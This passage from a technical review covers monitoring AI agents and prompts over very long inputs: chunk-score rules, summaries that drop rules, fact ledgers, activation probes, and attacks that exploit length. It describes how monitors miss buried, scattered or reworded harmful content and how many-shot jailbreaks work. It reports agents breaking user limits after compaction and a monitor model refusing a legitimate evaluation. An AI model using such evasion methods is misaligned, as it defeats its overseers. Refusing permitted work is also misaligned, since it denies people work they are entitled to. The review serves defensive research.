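$$K = \min(J, \max(1, \lceil \rho J \rceil))$$

With $\rho$ at 1%, $K$ is 3 for an input of 250 chunks, and the average in the example becomes 0.34. But $K$ grows with the input, so a single harmful chunk affects the average less in longer texts. A safety monitor could avoid this by using a fixed number of chunks.

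A count-based rule flags the input only if the monitor flags at least a set number of chunks. With 250 independent chunks and a 0.1% false-positive rate per chunk, requiring two flags instead of one cuts the false-positive rate for the whole input from 22% to 2.6%. With a 1% rate per chunk, keeping the whole-input rate below 1% would require eight flags. Either requirement could miss an attack that fits in one chunk. Overlapping the chunks can place a harmful passage in two of them, but it can also make one harmless passage cause two false alarms. Two flags from neighbouring chunks are therefore weaker evidence than two from distant ones.

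The operator can send suspicious chunks to a second, more accurate monitor instead of flagging the input immediately. If the first monitor has a 1% false-positive rate per chunk, an average of 2.5 chunks from a harmless 250-chunk input go to the second monitor, or about 10,000 of the input's million tokens. If the second monitor wrongly flags 1% of those chunks and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the false-positive rate for the whole input falls from 92% to about 2.5%. Recall also falls, because the second monitor can reject a correct flag. If each monitor independently catches 95% of harmful chunks, both will flag only about 90% of them.

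A second monitor helps much less if it wrongly flags the same harmless chunks as the first. In Raghav's experiment, stopping the agent at every alarm would have interrupted most harmless episodes, and adding a second check based on the text didn't fix this. A builder therefore has to measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on the chunks the first flags, since its rate on ordinary text may be far lower.

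## Judging evidence that is spread across the input

Splitting an input works when a single chunk contains enough to reveal the harm. Suppose instead that a user starts by asking an agent to organise a trip that costs no more than $1,000 in total. Over the next few hours, the agent pays $400 for a hotel, $350 for a train and $380 for a hired car. Each payment is below the limit, but together they come to $1,130.

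If these four facts fall in four different chunks, a monitor that judges each chunk separately reads one harmless instruction and three ordinary payments. Repeating the limit with every chunk doesn't help, because no single payment exceeds it. A better rule for combining chunk scores doesn't help either, because no such rule can distinguish this transcript from one where the user set the limit at $1,200 and the same payments were fine. The payment chunks would be identical in both transcripts and get the same scores, and a chunk that only states a limit is harmless whatever the figure.

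OpenAI similarly says that, for its long-running models, monitoring individual actions "no longer suffices to track the intent of the overall trajectory". A monitor that reads the whole transcript has all four facts, but misses more as the transcript grows. The alternative is to condense the transcript before the final judgement, but this can remove a fact that the judgement depends on.

### Summaries of summaries

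*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A language model first summarizes each prompt and its reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit in one context window. The model then reads them together, usually all from one user, and writes a report with a harm rating and citations to representative interactions, which human reviewers can open.

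This method suits harm that appears only in a pattern. A single request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its list of harms didn't cover them.

A monitor could catch the overspending in the trip example only if the first round of summaries kept the limit and all three amounts. A summary such as "Booked a hotel, a train and a car" would be accurate but useless for this purpose. If the summaries left out only the car payment, the total would appear to be $750, well within the limit.

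Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. If each of the four facts in the example had an independent 98% chance of being kept in the summary, all four would be kept 92% of the time. With 21 facts (a limit and 20 payments), this would fall to 65%. The staff rated whole summaries, so the real chance for a single amount could be higher or lower than 98%.

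The final reports are harder to check. Reviewers read a report first and opened the original interactions only if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation. This process can confirm or reject a flag, but it won't reveal harm that the summaries left out.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of hierarchical summarisation on agents carrying out malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Ordinary monitors typically caught 65% to 85% of these tasks. Hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer of two Claude models, but Tian and colleagues still considered monitoring unreliable. The agents could take only 15 steps by default, so the test provides little evidence about long transcripts. The detection rate counts only malicious tasks, so it doesn't show whether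 false alarms increased.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

Research on compaction gives a better idea of which facts summaries lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. On average, the agents omitted about one rule from their first summary and about two from their tenth, even though they were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

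Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task. A monitor's summariser has a different purpose and may drop fewer of these instructions. But a monitor that reads the agent's compacted context instead of the full record will be missing the same instructions as the agent.

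*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen of *LongGuard*) tested rules that included a $100 limit on purchases. Seven models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of episodes overall and the purchase limit in 43%. Cutting the compaction summaries from 300 words to 15 reduced the share that preserved the rule from 88% to 23%.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow anyway. A monitor probably has a similar weakness. It can recognise a leaked social security number without being told to look for one, but it can recognise a $150 purchase as a violation only if it knows about the $100 limit.

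Chen brought violations back to zero by reinserting the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Chen tested this only on agents, but a monitor's builder could similarly copy every limit and prohibition word for word into a separate list that the summariser can't change.

Summaries can also contain things that never happened. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser invented from an established fact. The paper's remedy is to check the summary against the history and remove unsupported entries. In the trip example, an invented $200 refund would bring the total below the limit and hide the violation.

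### Keeping a running record

A monitor can instead update a record as the agent works. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that stores the relevant facts as a state in ordinary software. Before each tool call runs, the monitor works out what the next state would be and checks it against a policy. For the trip, the state could be the total spent so far, $s$. With a proposed payment $p$ and a limit $B$, the check is

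$$s' = s + p, \qquad \text{block if } s' > B$$

The total goes from $0 to $400 to $750. Paying for the car would raise it to $1,130, so the monitor blocks that payment and the total stays at $750. The calculation is the same whether the payments are ten tokens apart or a million.

However, the software has to recognise every payment. If the agent pays through a web form instead of the payment tool, the software may not add the payment to its total. It also needs the correct limit, which the user may have written in ordinary language and changed later. To handle less predictable actions, *SafetyDrift* (2026) updates its record of the agent's safety state with fixed rules for 85% of steps and with a language model for the rest. The monitor then looks up the probability of a violation within the next few steps and intervenes if it is too high.

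A language model can also maintain the whole record. *TRACE* (2026) mentions MAGE, a system that keeps a "shadow memory" of possible threats, but warns that such systems have to pick out rare warning signs without reducing them to "brittle summaries". The risk of losing a warning sign is greatest if the model rewrites the record after every chunk. If a fact has an independent probability $q$ of surviving each rewrite, it survives $n$ rewrites with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.98$, a limit recorded in the first of 250 chunks would survive the remaining 249 rewrites less than 1% of the time. In a two-level summary, it would pass through only two summaries and survive 96% of the time.

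Real losses may build up more slowly. In Salle and colleagues' programming task, the first summary contained about 69% of the rules and the tenth contained 36%. If each summary had independently lost rules at the initial rate, 3% would have been left in the tenth. Part of the difference may be because some models kept most rules throughout while others dropped nearly all of them early. A builder can avoid repeated rewriting by only adding new entries to the record, but the record then grows with the transcript.

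Some systems add up suspicion scores instead of collecting facts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied cyberattacks that an attacker splits across several accounts. Its monitor groups similar requests from different users and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the sum passes a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together. In simulated traffic, this caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased.

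This approach works only if each part of an attack looks at least slightly suspicious. The three trip payments would each score close to zero, so their combined score would be too. To catch them, the monitor has to add up the payment amounts instead of the suspicion scores.

### Giving extracted facts to a separate judge

One model can also collect the relevant facts for another to judge. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, built an early evaluator of this kind to judge AI replies to instructions about long documents. It has three parts, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini:

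- The risk analyser reads the user's instruction and lists safe and unsafe ways of responding.
- The context summariser condenses the document, focusing on what is relevant to the instruction.
- The safety judge reads the analysis, the summary, the instruction and the full reply, then labels the reply safe or unsafe.

On 500 test cases, the evaluator was 92.0% accurate, compared with 89.6% without the summariser and 86.0% for GPT-4o mini on its own. Adding the summariser therefore gave a net gain of only 12 cases. The benchmark's documents are also short, averaging 5,424 words. The judge reads the whole reply, so no harmful text in the reply is lost, but the summary can leave out a detail of the document that makes the reply harmful.

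*Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a monitor that condenses the whole agent transcript before scoring it. In one call, a language model extracts a short ledger of facts from the transcript. In a separate call, a model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The paper compares this method with a standard monitor that reads the whole transcript and scores it directly.

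In the test transcripts, an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers added four kinds of violation. The table's last column gives the share of text that was padding in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens.

| Violation | Example | What the ledger contains | Padding |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wrong address | The agent pays an email address with one letter changed | The address and a pass or fail | 57.5% |
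| Wrong person | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, Jake, but the agent pays Olivia | The role, both names and a pass or fail | 53.0% |
| Split payment | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of a prohibited one of $9,500 | A count and list of payments | 6.1% |
| Broken restriction | The agent uses dining funds when the user has allowed payments only for a resort | The restriction, the action and a pass or fail | 53.1% |

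The transcripts fell into six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, with the violation at the beginning, middle or end. The researchers generated 20 transcripts for each combination of range and position and paired them with harmless versions. They tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, which were all several generations old by late 2026.

### The suspicion gap

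The study's main measure is the suspicion gap, the difference between the average scores of malicious and harmless transcripts:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

If malicious transcripts score 4 on average and harmless ones score 1.5, the gap is 2.5. A gap of zero means the two averages are equal, whether the monitor gives every transcript a high score or a low one.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard monitor's gap fell to almost zero beyond 50,000 tokens. It fell most for wrong addresses and split payments. For the other two kinds of violation, the gap was small at every length. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

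The ledger improved the detection of broken restrictions in all seven models. The detailed results are less uniform than the claim in the paper's abstract that the ledger restored calibration in every model. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, gained little on the more complex violations.

The gap doesn't show how many violations an operator would catch. If every harmless transcript scored 3.4 and every malicious one 3.5, the gap would be only 0.1, but a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. The researchers also measured how well the monitors ranked malicious transcripts above harmless ones, and found the ledger generally more consistent.

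### Why the ledger worked less well for split payments

The model that writes the ledger still reads the whole transcript, so finding facts in a long input is still difficult. The ledger probably helps in part because its prompt is narrower. The standard monitor looks for anything suspicious, while each ledger prompt targets one kind of violation, such as ignoring the user's restriction. An operator would need a separate prompt for each kind of harm and could still miss a kind that no one had anticipated.

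For three of the four violations, the ledger also includes a pass or fail verdict. The judge's instructions associate a pass with a score of 1 and a fail with a score of 4 or 5, so the first model's verdict largely determines the score. These results therefore don't show that separating facts from judgement caused the improvement.

Split payments are the exception, because their ledger has no verdict. Some models gave them lower suspicion scores, which the researchers attribute to the ledger's neutral wording. The ledger also omits the user's limit, which may matter just as much, because a list of three $3,100 payments doesn't show the judge that the user prohibited a transfer of $9,500. In the trip example, a better ledger would quote the $1,000 limit, list each payment and include a total calculated by software, though the study didn't test such a ledger.

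### Refusals by the monitor

Split payments also caused the standard monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, to refuse its task. It refused all of these transcripts up to 40,000 tokens long and 80% to 87% of the longer ones. The researchers think it misclassified the evaluation as a request to help with money laundering.

The ledger prompts prevented these refusals. They give the model a neutral role, such as "Log Parsing Engine", but they also state that the transcript is synthetic and that a human generated it for testing. The standard monitor's prompt doesn't include that statement. An operator monitoring real users couldn't truthfully include it, so the ledger might cause more refusals in practice. The judge must give the highest suspicion score to any ledger that contains a refusal, so a refusal on a harmless transcript would cause a false alarm.

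### Small samples and synthetic padding

Each length range has 60 transcripts, 20 at each of three positions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about ±0.4 for 60 malicious and 60 harmless transcripts, and ±0.7 for 20 of each. A gap of 1.5 would be clearly above zero, but modest differences between models or positions could be due to chance. The transcripts also aren't fully independent, because the researchers created them by rearranging and extending existing ones, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

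The original transcripts were about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, and the researchers lengthened them by inserting extra email and file searches. For three of the violations, more than half of the text in the longest transcripts was padding, and the mix of tools the agent used had changed substantially. This unusual behavior, as well as the length, could therefore have lowered the score gap. That explanation is weaker for the split-payment transcripts, which contained much less padding. People who reviewed some of the transcripts found that the added searches hadn't affected whether the tasks were solvable or safe.

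### False suspicion and missed harm

A monitor that stops distinguishing harmful text from harmless text can both raise false alarms and miss harm. The higher scores that standard monitors gave harmless transcripts beyond 30,000 tokens are therefore consistent with the studies that found more missed harm in longer inputs. If harmful and harmless transcripts both average 3.5 on the five-point scale, an operator who flags everything above 3 will get many false alarms, while one who raises the threshold to 4.5 will miss most violations.

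Martin and Roger capped their monitors' false-positive rate, which favoured misses over false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* reports average scores without a comparable limit, so excessive suspicion shows up directly in those scores.

This doesn't explain why the scores rose while most guard models became more likely to answer "safe". The researchers think models give higher suspicion scores when they can't keep track of the facts. The padding may also have raised the scores, because the standard monitor's scoring guide assigns a 3 to gathering information beyond the task's immediate needs and a 4 to gathering it for no apparent purpose. An agent that keeps searching unrelated emails and files fits those descriptions, even though, under the same prompt, accessing available information is never suspicious. Testing one monitor with the same instructions on both padded bank transcripts and long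 records of ordinary work would help separate the effect of length from that of the padding.

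## Reading the model's activations with probes

A probe reads activations the monitored model has already computed, so it doesn't need to process a long input a second time. Each token's activations depend on earlier text, so they can reflect context. For example, a probe could give the same upload command a low score after a request for a backup and a high score after an instruction to keep the folder private, provided the activations reflect that difference.

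Before the function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, a simple probe's score for token $t$ is

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ is the token's activations and $w$ and $b$ are learned values. A positive score leans towards "harmful" and a negative one towards "harmless". The rule that combines these scores largely determines how the probe behaves as inputs grow.

### Four ways to combine token scores

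*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several aggregation rules and introduced one of the four below, the maximum of rolling means. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the input and $m$ is the number in a short window.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t$ |
| Attention-weighted mean | $\frac{\sum_{t} a_t z_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t}$ |
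| Maximum | $\max_{t} z_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_{t \ge m} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} z_{t-k}$ |

In the attention-weighted mean, the probe learns a second list of values, $q$, which determines how much each token counts. In the examples that follow, the probe flags an input if the combined score is above zero.

### How averages lose a harmful passage

Suppose an input contains 200 harmful tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the mean is

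$$\frac{200 \times 5 + 800 \times (-1)}{1{,}000} = 0.2$$

and the probe flags the input. In an input of 1,000,000 tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{200 \times 5 + 999{,}800 \times (-1)}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx -1$$

and the probe misses it, although it scored every harmful token correctly. The mean drops below zero as soon as the input exceeds 1,200 tokens. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the million-token input scores only 0.0012 more than one with no harmful tokens at all, and ordinary differences between harmless inputs would be far larger than that.

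Attention weights delay this dilution but don't prevent it. If each harmful token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one (a difference of 5 in the exponent), the 200 harmful tokens hold 75% of the weight in a 10,000-token input, and the combined score is +3.5. In a million-token input, they hold 2.9%, and the score is −0.8. The score would stay above zero at that length only if each harmful token counted about 1,000 times as much as a harmless one.

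The position of the passage matters if the probe gives a verdict while the model is still reading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that a probe can update an attention-weighted mean $A$ one token at a time:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(z_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Here $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight so far, which tends to shrink as tokens accumulate. A probe that checked this running average after every token would flag the 200 harmful tokens if they came first, but the same tokens would barely move the average if they came after 900,000 harmless ones.

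### How the maximum produces false alarms

Taking the maximum removes dilution completely. The 200 harmful tokens give the input a score of +5 whether it has 1,000 tokens or a million. But, as with chunks, a single mistake can now flag the whole input. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold by mistake, and these mistakes are independent, the share of harmless million-token inputs the probe flags is

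$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The probe wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless 1,000-token inputs, so a builder who tested it only on short text would probably never see a false alarm.

Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for million-token inputs would require no more than about one mistake per 100 million tokens. To show with 95% confidence that a probe is this accurate, a builder would need to run it on about 300 harmless million-token inputs without a false alarm. If mistakes cluster, the true rate for whole inputs will be lower than the formula gives.

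Larger probes can have a related problem. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own learned values. Each head scores every token, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores. With more tokens, the highest score tends to rise by chance. If harmless scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average among 1,000 tokens and 4.9 among a million. These increases add up across heads, so a long harmless input can exceed a threshold set on short text even if no single token looks very suspicious.

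### Averaging over short windows

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores within each short window of neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the 200 harmful tokens in the example fill whole windows, so the input scores +5 at any length. A single harmless token that scores +5 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.4, too low to raise a flag. Two such tokens in the same window would give +0.2 and cause a false alarm. That would almost never happen if mistakes were independent, but a harmless mention of a nerve agent could raise the scores of several neighbouring tokens.

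Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, also found that mean probes do worse on long inputs. Their remedy was an exponential moving average, in which older tokens count for less and less, followed by a maximum:

$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha s_t + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the token's score after $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The probe stores only one number between tokens, so the rule is easy to run while a model is working. But the newest token supplies half of the average, so in the example, using scores before $\sigma$, one mistaken +5 after a run of −1s would still bring the average to +2.

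*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses windows of 16 tokens in training, for the same reason, and an exponential moving average when the probe is running. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, built on that design because it still raised false alarms when harmless conversations contained technical terms from biology or chemistry. In training, they replaced its loss with one based on the average of the $K$ highest-scoring windows:

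$$z_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar{z}_t$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score of the window that ends at token $t$. With $K$ fixed at 8, the harmful part doesn't lose influence as the input grows. The windows overlap, however, so one very high token score can raise all eight. He and colleagues therefore also penalised uneven scores in harmless training examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, the two changes together raised recall by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes. The weapons-related exchanges in their tests averaged about 3,000 tokens, so this result says little about inputs of a million.

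### Google DeepMind's tests near a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on much longer text. Their probes used activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. In most designs, a small neural network transformed the activations before the scoring step. The training set had only 3,175 prompts, none of them long. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting values and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation prompts.

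To make long harmless prompts, they took real coding requests from users and had Gemini name related software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept the projects with permissive licences and added their code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and none exceeded 1,040,000. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last project. They discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request also appeared in the training data. The published rates correspond to 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts in the final test.

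The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates $e_i$ on several kinds of prompt:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They give false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic and how important it is not to interrupt ordinary users. They used the same formula to rank the monitors on the test prompts, but the published test errors match a weight of 2 for misses, not 5.

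With a weight of 2, missing every long attack would add only 1.8 percentage points to a monitor's test error, while flagging every long harmless prompt would add 44. The attention probe had a lower test error than prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.53% against 3.71%), even though the probe missed far more of the long attacks. The separate rates are therefore more useful than the test error for choosing a monitor for long inputs.

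| Monitor | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False positives, long harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
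| MultiMax probe, default heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

These results show both failures from the worked examples. The mean probe caught 86% of short attacks but only two of the 231 long ones. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged more than four-fifths of the harmless prompts. That false-positive rate was more than ten times the rate with the default number of heads, which fits the idea that each extra head adds to the score of a long input.

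The researchers selected the rolling probe for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest one. It missed seven long attacks, which is consistent with a true miss rate between about 1.5% and 6%. It missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but the two sets used different requests, so length may not explain the difference.

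### Thresholds set on short prompts

The validation prompts were all short, so none of the probes had a threshold suited to a million tokens. The researchers repeated the selection with a weight of 1 for misses, which favours higher thresholds. On long prompts, the false-positive rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 0.87%. This suggests that the original threshold caused many of the false positives, though the new weighting may also have selected a different one of the 100 versions. Setting the threshold on long harmless prompts might reduce false positives further.

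The selected rolling probe had less room to improve. The new weights lowered its false-positive rate from 1.23% to 0.37% but raised its miss rate from 3.03% to 9.96%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed slightly smaller shares of long attacks than of short ones, unlike the frontier models that Martin and Roger tested on coding transcripts. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Here the harmful content was a request addressed to the model, often at one end of the prompt, while Martin and Roger hid a single command or a subtly dangerous job among an agent's actions. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, missed more than half of the long attacks. Google has since replaced all three.

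No monitor was best on every kind of prompt. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerged only over several turns, the rolling probe missed 26% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Flash also had the lowest overall test error, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling probe. Combining probes with language models can improve on either alone. The test covered only prompts, not the model's answers or an agent's actions.

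### Better aggregation or longer training data

When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the attention probe's training data, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, while its false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 1.17%. The probe apparently learned weights that let it detect a short harmful request among a million tokens.

This increased the training cost 22-fold, mostly because of the volume of activations. In a model with 5,120 activations per token at the chosen layer, at two bytes each, a million-token prompt takes up about 10 gigabytes, and a thousand such prompts take up about 10 terabytes. The activations no longer fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so software has to keep moving them in and out. The researchers wrote their own system for this, which used the hardware about five times more efficiently.

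The rolling probe achieved similar accuracy without any long training prompts, so better aggregation provided most of the benefit of the extra training. Avoiding long training prompts helps repeatedly, because a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, and a company that releases several models a year has to train a new probe for each. It helps even more when a builder wants to compare many designs. Kramár and colleagues generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The best designs also took maximums over the tokens, and the final one missed 4.76% of long attacks with 1.72% false positives. The probes' training data contained no long prompts, but AlphaEvolve used some to score the designs.

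Training on long text can still be useful. A rule based on ten-token windows works if a short stretch of activations clearly signals harm. If the signal is weak but runs through a whole document, averaging over more of the text could work better, and a builder would need long examples to find out. On nine public datasets where the test examples resembled the training examples, the researchers found that the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the rolling one.

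### A probe with memory for agent sessions

A probe can also learn what to remember instead of following a fixed rule. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent probe from Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe stores 128 numbers that summarise the session so far and updates them at every token. It learned from 52,387 conversations, most of them with AI agents and the longest about 221,000 tokens. A language model had split each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations, and labelled each one harmful or harmless.

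Probes located harmful requests more accurately when they were trained with labels for individual passages. In a matched comparison, these probes scored about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while probes trained with one label per conversation scored about 0.64. The probes trained with conversation labels were slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm (0.96 against 0.95). A probe can therefore classify whole sessions well and still fail to identify which action an operator should block.

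The recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations. Alfano and colleagues then ran it at the same threshold on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens.

| Probe | Harmless coding sessions flagged |
|---|---:|
| Recurrent | 0.56% |
| No memory of earlier tokens | 0.65% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 1.62% |

The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the main test, many of which involved cybersecurity, so its low false-positive rate on ordinary coding may not apply to security work.

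The evidence on recall covers much shorter inputs. All the probes and language models in the study became less accurate as more text preceded the passage they had to judge. The recurrent probe remained the most accurate, but only 29 conversations had at least 128,000 tokens before the passage. These conversations also differed in content from the shorter ones, so the decline may not be due to length alone. The study therefore shows that a probe can read a million tokens with few false alarms, but not how much harm it would catch at that length.

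### Attackers who adapt to the probe

Better aggregation makes a probe less sensitive to harmless filler, but an attacker can still reword a harmful request until its tokens score low. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite short attacks as stories, and kept only those that still led the protected model to give a harmful answer. The selected rolling probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, compared with 8.58% of ordinary short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect attacks, missed 20.65% of the rewritten ones.

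An attacker can also try many times. After AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for writing attacks, a single attempt got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer 26% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in five attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

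Other results look better, but they don't come from testing a probe alone against an attacker that adapts. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam by an automated attacker called Shade. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid it.

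People spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found one serious weakness and no method that worked for all eight target questions. But that system passes suspicious exchanges from the probe to a fine-tuned language model, so the result doesn't show how well the probe alone would have resisted these attacks. The study's separate comparison of probes used recorded attacks and cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens.

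Cunningham and colleagues warn that a probe might be less robust under direct attack because it is part of the model being attacked. Anyone who can download that model can compute the same activations, train a similar probe and test attacks against it in private, which may make probes easier for attackers to study than other monitors. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would detect a model that tries to hide its own misbehavior.

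## Attacks that use length to hide harmful content

An attacker who controls a prompt can use its length to bury a harmful request in harmless text, supply many examples that shift the model's behaviour, scatter a request across the input, or push harmful content beyond what a monitor reads. These attacks exploit different weaknesses, so a defence against one may not work against another.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on its monitor

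The model's training to refuse and a separate monitor usually both guard against harmful requests. Some attacks that use length work mainly against one of these safeguards.

| Use of length | Acts on | Why it can work | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying a request | Model and monitor | The request gets a small share of attention | Judging the input in chunks |
| Supplying many examples | Mainly the model | The model continues the pattern in the examples | Screening or changing the prompt before the model reads it |
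| Scattering a request | Model and monitor | No single passage reveals the request | Judging the whole history, or the answer together with the prompt |
| Exceeding the monitor's reach | Monitor | The model reads text that the monitor doesn't | Reading everything, or reporting what went unread |

If a monitor screens prompts and blocks those it flags, an attack succeeds only when the monitor misses the prompt and the model answers it. Suppose the model answers a certain kind of attack 40% of the time and the monitor misses it 35% of the time. If these failures are independent, the attack succeeds 14% of the time. If the same prompts tend to defeat both the monitor and the model, the success rate could be as high as 35%.

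In other settings, only one safeguard has to fail. A monitor that reviews conversations afterwards can't stop the model from answering, so the attacker only has to get past the model's refusal. When an agent itself misbehaves, as in Martin and Roger's tests, there is no refusal to overcome, so the monitor is the only obstacle.

### Requests buried in harmless text

In 2025, Shah and colleagues described NINJA, a needle-in-a-haystack jailbreak that places a harmful request inside a long, harmless text. Later measurements by defenders suggest that most models resist this fairly well. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* (2026), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues placed 100 harmful requests, each left whole, in text from books and gave them to 15 models. On average, 100% of responses were safe without the book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it, and 95% with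 64,000.

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of that drop. It gave safe responses to only 55% of the requests at 64,000 tokens, while every other model stayed at 91% or above. A response counted as unsafe only if a grading model gave it the highest score for harm, so the safe responses include weak or incomplete answers as well as refusals.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that became practical as context windows grew. The prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. In the accompanying paper of the same name, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently.

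Success rose with the number of examples, $n$, according to a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

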